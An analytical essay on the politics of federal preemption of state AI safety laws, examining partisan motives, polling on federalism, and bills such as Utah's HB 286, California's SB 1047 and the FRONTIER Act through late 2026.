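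The parties did differ in how they preempted. Floors made up 57 percent of preemption laws under Democratic Houses but 33 percent under Republican Houses, where the rest were ceilings. The gap was wider in public health and consumer safety, where 75 percent of preemptions under Democrats were floors, compared with 36 percent under Republicans. A 2009 credit card law, passed under Democrats, let states add protections for cardholders, while a 2001 Republican measure on electric bicycles explicitly overrode stricter state rules. SoRelle and Walker (2016) add in *Partisan Preemption* that Democrats favored floors particularly for consumer protection and civil rights, and Republicans favored ceilings particularly for business and commerce.

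A policy motive explains both why each side used federal power when it had the chance and why one side wrote floors and the other wrote ceilings. A party motive would explain only the first. Democrats did not always write floors, however, since more than two in five preemption laws enacted under Democratic Houses took some other form.

The count covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out the concealed-carry bills and the 2009 climate bill, which are good evidence of what each party wanted. It also gives a rule about electric bicycles the same weight as a rule for a whole industry. And since a law also needs the approval of the Senate and usually the president, a ceiling enacted under a Democratic House may have been a concession to Republicans.

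An older study by Ann Bowman and George Krause examined how decentralized American policy was between 1947 and 1998 and found no significant variation. According to Glaser, Berry and Schildkraut's *Ideology and Support for Federalism in Theory—And in Practice*, Bowman and Krause similarly concluded that politicians in both parties pursue the policies they want with whatever power they have, national or local.

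### What states do when the other party runs Washington

Parties also use the states they control to make up for losing power in Washington. In *Partisan Misalignment and the Counter-Partisan Response*, Miras and Rouse (2022) tested this idea using changes in how liberal each state's policies were overall from 1974 to 2019. They expected states run by the party out of power nationally to become more active, and found that both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states had pushed policy further in their own direction.

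That result fits Bulman-Pozen's theory of partisan federalism, but a policy motive would produce it too. A party that cannot pass a law in Congress will try to pass it in state legislatures, whether it wants to embarrass the president or simply wants the law.

Passing state laws is also different from defending the right of states to pass them. Utah, for instance, can write its own environmental rules and still challenge California's in court. So the study is better evidence of where AI laws are likely to come from than of who will defend them. Even on where they come from, it is incomplete, because Utah's failed AI safety bill came from a Republican legislator while a Republican was president.

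### Do conservative voters mean it?

Voters on the right are more likely than voters on the left to endorse state power. Researchers disagree about whether they keep endorsing it when doing so means giving up something else they want.

For many years the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the federal government should run only what local governments cannot. John Dinan and Jac Heckelman used the answers in a 2020 article to see how attitudes changed with the party in control of Washington. According to a summary by Glaser and colleagues, Republicans and conservatives were more supportive of federalism whichever party was in charge. Democrats and liberals were much more likely to support devolution, the transfer of power from Washington to states and localities, when Republicans controlled the federal government.

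A poll from spring 2020 points the same way. Data for Progress' *Public Opinion about Federalism during the Coronavirus Pandemic* repeated Pew's question and found that 69 percent of liberals agreed, up from 56 percent in 2012, when Barack Obama was president. Agreement among conservatives rose less, from 84 percent in 2012. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, suspected that liberals were thinking of the big cities and large states their own side governed. But the pandemic had just begun, and many people may have been judging Washington's response to it.

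Glaser and colleagues looked for issues where a person's general view of federalism would conflict with their policy preference. The table shows the share of each group that sided with states or localities.

| Subject | Year | President | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion laws | 2021 | Biden | 29% | 62% |
| School prayer | 2000–2018 | Several | 41% | 67% |
| Painkiller abuse | 2015 | Obama | 51% | 69% |
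| California's car standards | 2017 | Trump | 72% | 55% |
| California's car standards | 2018 | Trump | 83% | 58% |

The abortion survey predates the Supreme Court's reversal of *Roe v. Wade*, so giving states a larger role would have helped opponents of abortion. Conservatives who favored legal abortion should therefore have preferred federal control if they were choosing based on policy. But 61 percent of them chose the states, almost the same share as among conservatives who opposed abortion. Liberals did divide by policy, with 26 percent of those who favored legal abortion choosing the states, compared with 52 percent of those who opposed it. But the survey included only 72 conservatives who favored legal abortion and 27 liberals who opposed it.

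The school prayer result is less convincing. Pollsters asked whether people approved of the Supreme Court's rule that no state or local government may require Bible readings in public schools, and Glaser and colleagues treated disapproval as the federalist answer. But someone could disapprove because they wanted Bible readings. Fifty-nine percent of conservatives who never attend religious services disapproved, which is some evidence against that explanation, but a person can value school prayer as a tradition without going to church.

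Glaser and colleagues chose painkillers as their test issue because neither side had an obvious policy reason to prefer the states, and they call it a pure test of principle. But in 2015 Obama was president and most governors were Republicans, so conservatives also had a partisan reason to trust the states.

The car standards are a much better test. Conservatives had reasons of both policy and party to side with Washington, since they tend to dislike strict environmental rules and in 2017 and 2018 a Republican administration was moving against California's power to set them. Most of them still sided with California, including 52 percent of those who did not believe in climate change. Republican officials sided with Washington when Ohio and eleven other states went to court in support of the Trump administration.

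Even this evidence is imprecise, because each survey included only about 200 conservatives. The margin of error was around seven points, so the 55 percent in 2017 could easily have been an even split. The questions also didn't tell people where Trump or their own state's officials stood. Conservative support for California was well below the 79 percent of conservatives who agreed in 2020 that Washington should run only what cannot be run locally. The two figures come from different surveys, but the gap suggests that disliking a policy reduces conservatives' support for the states without eliminating it. Glaser and colleagues accept that there is some erosion.

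In the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic web survey, respondents said which government should handle the coronavirus and which one they trusted more to do it. Seventy-six percent of liberals thought the federal government should, but with Trump in charge only 24 percent trusted it more than their state. Conservatives' answers differed little, at 43 and 49 percent. Liberals therefore seem to have still believed in federal responsibility but lost faith in the people carrying it out. That position is hard to call unprincipled, and it is close to that of Democrats who want federal AI rules but not from this administration.

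Glaser and colleagues also tested which arguments for state power appeal to each side. The idea that states can experiment with policy, which the AI coalition often puts as "laboratories of democracy," won agreement from 57 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives, so the coalition's favorite phrase is about equally acceptable to both sides. "States' rights," the phrase Markey and Warren chose, is much more popular with conservatives, 87 percent of whom thought it was an important principle, compared with 52 percent of liberals. Glaser and colleagues found that racial attitudes explained part of that phrase's appeal, though not all.

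### Ideology, party and change over time

Rendleman and Rogowski (2022), in *Americans' Attitudes Toward Federalism*, think that many earlier studies confused views about federalism with trust in a governor or president. Such trust is a judgment about the people in office, and views about federalism ought to outlast them. Rendleman and Rogowski wanted to measure these more lasting views.

In May 2020, 2,052 American adults answered an online survey about how far they agreed with ten statements. The statements ranged from mild, such as that state governments can address problems faster than the national government, to radical, such as that states should have the right to secede. The researchers combined the answers into a score from zero to one, with higher scores for people who favored state power, and then looked for what predicted it.

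Party made almost no difference to support for state power. After accounting for ideology and demographic traits, Democrats and Republicans both scored within about 0.01 of independents. Having a governor from one's own party made no clear difference either. Ideology had a modest effect, with a gap of about 0.08 between very conservative and very liberal respondents, against a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores) of 0.14. People who thought their state had handled the pandemic well also favored state power somewhat more. Rendleman and Rogowski concluded that attitudes to federalism reflect core values more than short-term political interests.

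That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The researchers surveyed people only once, under one president, so they cannot show that attitudes are stable, and they themselves recommend studying how attitudes change over time. Party and ideology also overlap heavily in the United States, so holding ideology constant leaves party with less to explain. The whole model explained only about 6 percent of the variation in people's scores on federalism.

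In May 2026, Ipsos put the same ten statements to 1,059 adults for researchers at Florida State University. *Federalism Part 2* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth, 2026) reports that 74 percent thought states should take more responsibility for problems within their borders, including 86 percent of conservatives and 67 percent of liberals. The researchers also gathered answers from 14 surveys between 1987 and 2026 to Pew's old question about what Washington should run. In both parties, agreement was three percentage points higher when the other party held the White House.

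On this evidence, both parties shift by the same small amount, whereas Dinan and Heckelman found that mainly Democrats shifted. The Florida researchers used more recent surveys and adjusted for which party controlled Congress, which may explain the difference. However, their series contains no survey from Biden's presidency, so it can't show how Republicans reacted to the most recent Democratic administration. Later surveys also added a neutral answer, which makes comparisons with earlier ones uncertain.

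Republicans look less steady in their support for state government when the question is about their own state. Goldberg and colleagues asked whether state governments were faster, cheaper and better at finding solutions than Washington, and scored the answers from one to five. Republicans averaged 3.76 in strongly Republican states but only 3.21 in strongly Democratic ones. Democrats showed the reverse pattern, averaging 3.74 in strongly Democratic states and 3.44 in strongly Republican ones. HuffPost's *Both Parties Seem To Be Having A Change Of Heart* describes a similar pattern in a poll from early in Trump's first term. Republicans were 34 points more likely to think their state government had too much power if the governor was a Democrat, and Democrats were 16 points more likely to think so if the governor was a Republican.

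So Republican voters' views on federalism may depend less than Democrats' on which party controls Washington, but they seem to depend at least as much on which party runs their state. A Republican in California who generally likes state power may not much like Sacramento regulating AI.

### Why concrete questions give different answers

Doherty, Touchton and Lyons (2024), in *Partisanship and Support for Devolving Concrete Policy Decisions to the States*, used the 2022 Cooperative Election Study to see whether people wanted states or the national government to decide on particular policy proposals, rather than asking about federalism in general. Democrats and Republicans often differed substantially, and most of the difference came from the people most likely to have heard politicians signal their party's position. In both parties, support for leaving a decision to the states also depended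 on which party controlled the respondent's state legislature.

This seems to contradict what Rendleman and Rogowski found two years earlier, but their survey contains a hint of the same thing. They also asked which level of government should control each of nine policy areas. Party had almost no connection with people's general federalism score. But among people with the same score and ideology, Democrats were about 16 points less likely than independents to want states or localities to control health policy, and about 14 points less likely for social welfare.

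The likely reason is that people answer the two kinds of question with different information. When they are asked whether states should take more responsibility, with no policy or politician mentioned, they rely on a general feeling about large and small governments. When they are asked about a particular policy, they can work out which government would give them the result they want. If they follow politics, they may also know which side their party has taken. That would explain why partisan differences were concentrated among people most exposed to elite cues.

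People do hold general views about federalism, and these help predict which level of government they want to control specific policies. Rendleman and Rogowski's score of these views predicted support for state or local control in seven of the nine policy areas. Goldberg and colleagues, using a similar score, found a connection in eight of nine. In their data, a person one standard deviation higher on the scale was about 12 points less likely to want national control of health policy. But people who generally prefer state control can still abandon that preference when a policy matters enough to them.

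Answers to questions about federal regulation, which are closer to AI policy than questions about federalism, change much more with the president's party than answers to Pew's general question do. *Federalism Part 1* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth 2026) combines surveys from 1974 to 2025 that asked about the regulation of industries such as banking, health insurance and technology. It estimates that 28 percent of Republicans see too little federal regulation under Republican presidents, compared with 16 percent under Democratic ones. Among Democrats, 30 percent see too much under Democratic presidents and 41 percent under Republican ones. These shifts are about four times as large as the three-point change on Pew's question.

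The State Policy Network, a conservative group that supports think tanks in the states, asked half of its respondents whether states or the federal government should take the lead, and asked the other half the same question with a mention of abortion. It reports that support for the states was 47 percent when the question mentioned abortion, 15 points lower than for the broad idea of federalism. Republicans were much more comfortable than Democrats with leaving abortion to the states. Conservative states had already shown that they would restrict abortion, so people could guess what state power would mean in practice.

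Answer options also make a surprising difference. Rendleman and Rogowski made people either agree or disagree, and 45 percent agreed that states should have the right to secede. The Florida researchers offered a neutral answer in 2026, and 22 percent agreed. The share who thought the national government should do more to solve pressing problems was 79 percent in the earlier survey and 48 percent in the later one. The surveys were six years apart, but it seems unlikely that half of the people who supported a right to secede changed their minds in that time.

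The same problem affects the claim that liberals shifted under Trump. Data for Progress found in 2020 that 69 percent of liberals wanted Washington to run only what could not be run locally. In the Cooperative Election Study that year, which had a neutral option, 43 percent of liberals agreed with the same statement. Compared with the 56 percent of 2012, the first figure suggests that liberals moved toward the states, and the second suggests that they moved away. Small shifts between surveys by different pollsters are therefore weak evidence about voters' principles.

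### Who voters want to regulate AI

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65 percent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats, 72 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans, and only 7 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too much. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that majorities in both parties supported five federal proposals to regulate AI, although many respondents found the argument that regulation would harm innovation persuasive.

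Fewer voters seem to care that the rules come from the states. When Annenberg asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government. A May 2026 Politico poll found that 59 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set the rules. At the time, some conservative activists were attacking the White House for opposing Utah's AI bill.

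Two Fox News polls show that voters' answers about who should oversee AI depend on the choices they are given. In December 2025, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. The states were ahead of Congress alone but behind Congress and the president combined, at 35 percent. In May 2026, voters rated each option separately. Fifty-four percent wanted the tech industry to have a great deal of responsibility, 51 percent the federal government and 39 percent the states. Many voters evidently wanted more than one of them involved.

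That would explain how the same public could favor federal leadership and still dislike the 2025 moratorium. An advocacy poll from that year, *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws*, found that voters, including Republicans, did not want Congress to use the budget bill to preempt state AI rules. Its framing was sympathetic, since its other findings were largely about dangers to children, such as the 93 percent of voters who were worried about children seeing highly sexualized AI content. But a person can want Washington to lead and also object to it blocking state protections before it has written any of its own. Most of the politicians who opposed the moratorium gave roughly that reason.

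How people classify AI probably matters too. In the Florida survey of May 2026, 83 percent thought the national government should be mainly responsible for foreign affairs, while 72 percent preferred state or local responsibility for law enforcement. Supporters of preemption talk about competition with China, and opponents talk about protecting children and consumers. Each side is in effect asking voters to put AI in the category where they already favor the right level of government. (Goldberg and colleagues did not include AI among their nine areas, so this is a guess about how voters would react.)

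Trust in federal regulators has also moved with the party in power. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI. Goldberg and colleagues found in December 2025 that 56 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans thought the federal government had too much influence over technology and social media companies. Given the Annenberg results, these Democrats probably don't want less regulation. They may be thinking of the Trump administration's dealings with the companies, since, as Goldberg and colleagues point out, government influence can mean many things besides regulation.

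The 59 percent of Trump voters who want federal rules may therefore include many who want them only while Trump is president. A poll cannot distinguish these voters from those who think AI is a national matter unless its questions vary who is in charge.

Glaser and colleagues discuss a 2007 experiment by Cindy Kam and Robert Mikos on attitudes toward a federal ban on physician-assisted suicide. Participants responded when prompted to think about the value of devolution, and arguments from political elites influenced them significantly. This suggests that voters can care about federalism when politicians give them a reason to, and may stop thinking about it when politicians stop raising it. But the experiment tested arguments for state power, not party labels.

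None of these AI polls tried anything similar. A pollster could describe the same preemption bill to everybody, telling half that Republicans wrote it and half that Democrats did. If Democratic voters liked the bill much better when told Democrats wrote it, Democratic senators would risk little backlash from their voters by supporting a federal ceiling written by their own party.

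## What has the AI coalition done when party and position conflicted?

Polls have not shown how voters would react if their own party wrote a preemption bill, but some politicians have already had to choose between their party and their position. Since December 2025, Republicans in the coalition have had to oppose their own party's president or give way. Democrats had to decide what to do about state AI laws after winning both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Two older disputes, one over a California safety bill and one over car emissions, also show how coalition members treated state authority when it was inconvenient.

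### Republicans and their own president

The Utah bill that failed after a unanimous committee vote was HB 286, sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. It would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's leaders that it opposed the bill outright and did not think amendments could fix it. Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers, so the president's own party decided the bill's fate. The leader of Utah's Federalism Commission had wanted the state to back California's governor in defending proper state powers, but Utah's legislators didn't defend their own bill against a Republican president.

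Industry opposed HB 286 too, and some legislators may have been glad of an excuse to drop it. But the committee vote suggests Republicans were comfortable with the bill until the White House intervened.

Florida is a less clear case. Governor Ron DeSantis proposed a set of AI protections in December 2025, and the state Senate passed a version of them in early 2026. The House, also Republican, let the bill die in the regular session. Its speaker, Daniel Perez, agreed with Trump that the federal government should set the rules. However, Perez and DeSantis had been fighting for a year over immigration and the budget, so the House might have blocked the governor's bill regardless of Trump's position.

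Democratic-led states kept passing laws to regulate AI developers. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act after Trump's order, and Illinois then passed SB 315, which requires annual independent safety audits of the largest developers. The order threatened every state's broadband money, so the threat alone does not explain why Utah stopped and Illinois did not. Two likely reasons are party loyalty and Democrats' stronger support for this kind of law.

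Among Republican governors, DeSantis resisted most openly. Days before Trump signed the order, he pointed out that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation, although Congress could. He kept asking for a Florida law afterward. He leaves office in January 2027 and will then no longer have a governor's institutional motive to defend state power. If he still defends state AI laws after that, it will be better evidence of principle than anything he did as governor.

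Marsha Blackburn moved the other way. The Tennessee senator helped defeat the moratorium, but nine months later, in March 2026, she released a draft bill to write Trump's December order into law. She called for "one federal rulebook for AI," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. She had opposed the moratorium because it would leave artists and children unprotected until Congress acted, and her draft includes protections for both. She probably cared about those protections all along, and about state power only while the states were providing them.

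House Democrats introduced a bill the same week to ensure states could keep passing AI safeguards. So by the spring, one of the coalition's best-known Republicans was working on a federal replacement for state laws while Democrats were trying to protect those laws.

Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House, told reporters in June that he was looking at "preemption at the federal level on bad local policies," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). This is a policy motive, since he objected only to "bad" local policies and would presumably leave good ones in place.

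Celeste Maloy, a House Republican from Utah, is the most interesting exception. In May 2025 she voted for the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, though she was voting on the whole budget. In November 2026 she joined two Democrats in proposing a federal AI safety bill that she said "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own." The defeat of HB 286, or hearing from constituents who supported it, may have influenced her. Her timing also fits a party motive, because Republicans had just lost Congress, and a Republican who expects Democrats to write federal AI law has a new reason to keep some authority in Utah. Whatever her motive, she departed from the president's position while he was still in office.

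### The California Democrats who opposed SB 1047

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. On August 15, 2024, eight of the state's Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

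Joe Biden was president and Democrats ran California, so the eight were not defending one party's government against the other's. They thought the methods for testing AI models were immature, and they complained that the bill would hold developers to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had not yet written. In part, they wanted federal work to come first. But they also thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical disasters and neglected present harms such as discrimination and fake intimate images, an objection that would apply equally to a federal bill. Several of them represented Silicon Valley, where many companies and investors opposed the bill.

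Asking a governor for a veto is also different from asking Congress to take away a state's power. The letter left California free to pass another law, which it did a year later when Newsom signed SB 53. Someone who believed firmly in state authority could have signed the letter without contradiction.

Eshoo and Cárdenas left Congress in January 2025. The other six voted against the budget bill containing the moratorium, as did every other House Democrat, but they had many other reasons to oppose that bill.

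Peters has taken the clearest position since. He supported the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 that would have preempted some state AI laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and he is the only one of the eight among them. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes him praising the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

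Peters opposed a strict California bill under Biden and backed federal preemption under Trump, which is good evidence that party does not drive his position. He may believe on principle that AI models are a national matter. He may also prefer rules that the industry finds easier to live with, although the FRONTIER Act would impose audits that California's SB 53 does not. His record does not show which of these two motives explains his position.

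### Lori Trahan's offer of a ceiling

On June 4, 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Democrats, Peters and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, and two more Republicans joined them. The draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI.

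This intruded on the states much less than the 2025 moratorium, and it came with federal rules. Large developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and hire licensed outside auditors twice a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that most of these duties closely matched the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The twice-yearly audits went further than any of the three state laws.

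But the federal rules were weaker on some points. Developers would have had 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, as in California, while New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. A state that wanted reports within 48 hours would have had to accept 15 days in most cases and wait three years to try again. The Future of Privacy Forum also pointed out that many state laws do not separate development from use. A chatbot law that required a company to change how it trained its model might have counted as regulating either one.

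The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have overseen this, would also have lost its authority after three years, according to Roll Call. The ceiling and much of the federal oversight would therefore have expired together unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan's own side objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had organized letters against the moratorium, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose any ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, complained that the draft would turn the existing floor into a federal ceiling. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and the ACLU also opposed the preemption clause. On the day of the release, three House Democrats who lead a party commission on AI rejected the draft because it did not "meet the enormity of the moment."

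One of the three, Ted Lieu of California, did not object to federal rules in principle. He told reporters that his commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year "for when Democrats are in control." Lieu could have meant that Democrats would write better rules, which is a policy motive, or that Democrats should be the ones to write them, which is closer to a party motive. Because a Republican majority was offering a weak federal law, both motives gave him reason to oppose it.

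Trahan was less patient. She told reporters on June 9 that "something needs to happen this year," according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). It's hard to find a party motive in her offer of new powers for a Republican administration and limits on states that her own party mostly governed, at least where AI developers were concerned.

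### The narrower bill of July

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with a considerably changed preemption clause. The clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas concerned with catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

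The bill would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the sponsors' summary as reported in *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI.

The July bill was narrower than the June draft but longer-lasting, because it dropped the three-year limit. The LessWrong post also noted that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, the ban on state disclosure rules might survive.

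The text has two other gaps that would matter to anybody who wants strict rules:

- Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits, but the preemption clause has no such delay. For up to a year, states might be unable to enforce their laws while the federal ones had not yet begun. (A court could avoid this by deciding that existing state laws are not "new" obligations, though the sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to include them.)
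- The federal duties would apply only to developers of the largest models, and the heavier ones only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. But the preemption clause covers anyone who builds an AI model. A smaller developer could therefore face no federal rule about catastrophic risk and no state rule either, which is what Nash called null preemption. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

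Even so, several critics of the June draft viewed the July bill more favorably. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the draft because of its preemption clause, then endorsed the July bill as the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. A June commentary from the Institute for Law & AI praised the draft as the best attempt yet at a federal framework but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers. In July the institute's Charlie Bullock called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had signed the 2025 joint letter against preemption, thought the new version was meaningfully better than the June draft but still had important problems. Both comments come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise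 compiled by the bill's sponsor, so it includes few critics.

These groups accepted a federal ceiling on the state laws they had spent a year defending, once the ceiling was narrow enough and the federal rules were strong enough. The AI safety groups do seem to have been motivated by policy, as suggested earlier. A good enough federal bill could therefore draw some of the most active campaigners out of the coalition.

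Other groups held out. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

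The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and stayed there. It will lapse in January.

### After the election

On November 19, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan put forward a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) wrote that the bill would also give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses as well as incidents, and let the government pause a model if its developer failed to deal with a catastrophic risk.

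On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Maloy released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety plans and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three released a draft of the full text on December 2, Targeted News Service reported.

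The table sets these proposals beside the 2025 moratorium.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | For how long | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all regulation of AI | Ten years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years | Safety plans, audits twice a year, incident reports |
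| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, in three areas | No end date | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | None that are stricter than the federal rules | Not applicable | As in July, plus near-miss reports, evaluators inside companies and power to pause models |
| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | None that are stricter than the federal rules | Not applicable | Safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency power |

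In five months, Trahan moved from a broad temporary ceiling to a narrow permanent one, and then to a floor. Only the move to a floor came after the election.

### Why did the offer change?

Trahan and Jacobs proposed strict federal laws that did not override the states, though they could have proposed one that did. The simplest version of the party motive predicts the opposite. If Democrats defended the states in 2025 because Republicans ran Congress, they should have lost interest once they were about to run it themselves.

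In June and again in July, Trahan was willing to deny states the last word on making AI rules stricter. She might have come to believe that they should have it, but her December essay makes that harder to believe. In it, she recalled "how close we have come to disaster" with the 2025 moratorium, and explained that it would have erased the laws in Illinois, California and New York, the same three laws her July bill would have overridden. She could fairly answer that her bill, unlike the moratorium, would have put similar federal rules in their place. That answer defends the rules but gives no reason to care which government makes them.

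A second reading is that the election gave her more bargaining power. In the same essay she wrote that requirements like those in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress." In July, Subramanyam had similarly called for a bill that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law." Trahan was writing about the strength of the safety requirements, not about preemption, so her words are only indirect evidence that she had been giving up state authority in exchange for Republican votes. But Obernolte wanted to prevent a patchwork of state laws, and a ceiling of some kind was the obvious concession to make for his support.

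The threat to the states had also shrunk. In the summer of 2026 a Republican Congress could still have passed a much broader preemption bill, and a narrow one may have seemed like a way to prevent that. From January, Republicans will not be able to bring such a bill to a vote by themselves. State laws will stay in force if Congress does nothing, so Democrats have less reason to give anything up.

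More bargaining power does not by itself explain why Trahan used it for the states, since she could have kept the ceiling and sought stricter rules instead. The Democrats' usual preference for floors, visible in past preemption laws and in the fight over car emissions, helps explain her choice. That preference can't explain the June and July bills, but it does explain what a Democrat would ask for once she had to concede less. The two explanations work better together, because Democrats who want strict AI rules ask for floors but accept ceilings when they think they can get nothing else.

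Trahan was also under pressure, because after the election her bill would depend much more on the fellow Democrats who had rejected her June draft, including Lieu's commission and the unions. She may have dropped the ceiling because her new majority would not have voted for it. If so, her own view of federalism matters less for the future than how many Democrats and their allies would refuse a ceiling.

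It is too early to rule out a party motive, because the presidency has not changed hands. Under the July bill, an official chosen by Trump's Commerce secretary would have written the minimum safety requirements and licensed the auditors. Trump's appointees will presumably run any federal system that Congress creates before January 2029. A Democrat who distrusted them would want California and New York to remain able to act, whatever Congress did, but might accept a federal ceiling on state rules under a Democratic president.

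The new offer's sponsors have also given up very little so far. A bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and he has asked for a minimally burdensome national standard. Democrats will have to show how much they value state authority if Trump or Senate Republicans offer to accept tough federal rules in exchange for a ceiling on state rules. Judging by their response in July, many of the safety groups would probably want Democrats to take that deal. Unions and privacy groups probably wouldn't, since a bill about catastrophic risk would do little for their members.

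### The attorneys general who wanted it both ways

Fifteen Republican attorneys general signed the May 2025 letter asking Congress not to override state AI laws. Nine of their offices had joined *Ohio v. EPA*, the 2022 case seeking to end California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars.

| Office | Signed the November 2025 AI letter too | Attorney general in 2022 | Attorney general in 2025 |
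|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | No | Leslie Rutledge | Tim Griffin |
| Indiana | Yes | Todd Rokita | Todd Rokita |
| Kentucky | Yes | Daniel Cameron | Russell Coleman |
| Louisiana | Yes | Jeff Landry | Liz Murrill |
| Mississippi | Yes | Lynn Fitch | Lynn Fitch |
| Ohio | Yes | Dave Yost | Dave Yost |
| Oklahoma | No | John O'Connor | Gentner Drummond |
| South Carolina | Yes | Alan Wilson | Alan Wilson |
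| Utah | Yes | Sean Reyes | Derek Brown |

(Nebraska, which appears on one version of the November list, also joined the emissions case.)

The offices that signed in May but stayed out of the emissions case were New Hampshire, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee and Virginia.

Rokita, Fitch, Yost and Wilson are the best evidence because all four made both choices and then signed the second AI letter after Trump had endorsed preemption. Party loyalty does not explain their position, since they were willing to disagree with a Republican president about AI. They also can't have been defending state authority in general, because they had asked a court to take it away from California.

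Of the ten Republican offices that signed both AI letters, seven had joined the lawsuit over cars, compared with two of the five that dropped out after the first letter. These numbers are too small to mean much, but they don't suggest that the Republicans who opposed Trump over AI were unusually attached to federalism.

These officials could cite their complaint that the law on car emissions favored California, a preference with no parallel in AI law. They might also argue that each state should govern only its own residents, so Arkansas may ban fake nude images at home but California may not shape the cars that people in other states buy.

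That is a respectable principle, but it would also be a reason to oppose SB 53 and the other laws on AI developers that the coalition is now defending. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might appeal to an attorney general who held that principle, because the bill would override those laws in three mostly Democratic states and leave Ohio free to enforce its consumer protection laws and protect children.

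## Can a coalition last if few of its members are principled?

Few members of the coalition seem to value state authority for its own sake. Some attorneys general, for example, defended state AI laws while suing to end California's power over car emissions. Some legal scholars think state authority can survive even if few people value it that way.

### The case that instrumental support is enough

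Bulman-Pozen starts from the fact that, with fifty states, the party that loses the presidency always keeps control of some of them. In 2013, with a Democrat as president, Republicans held the governorship and the legislature in 23 states. Officials in such states have reason to sue the federal government, pass laws the president dislikes and run federal programs slowly. When the presidency changes hands, they lose interest and the other party's officials take over, so state authority always has defenders.

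In 2000 the law professor Larry Kramer argued that parties protect the states because members of Congress need state politicians' help to get elected, and so listen to them. Bulman-Pozen thinks this describes the loose parties of the mid-twentieth century, and that rivalry between ideological parties now does more to protect the states. Utah's failed AI bill fits her view better than Kramer's, since a Republican White House did not defer to Utah's Republican legislators.

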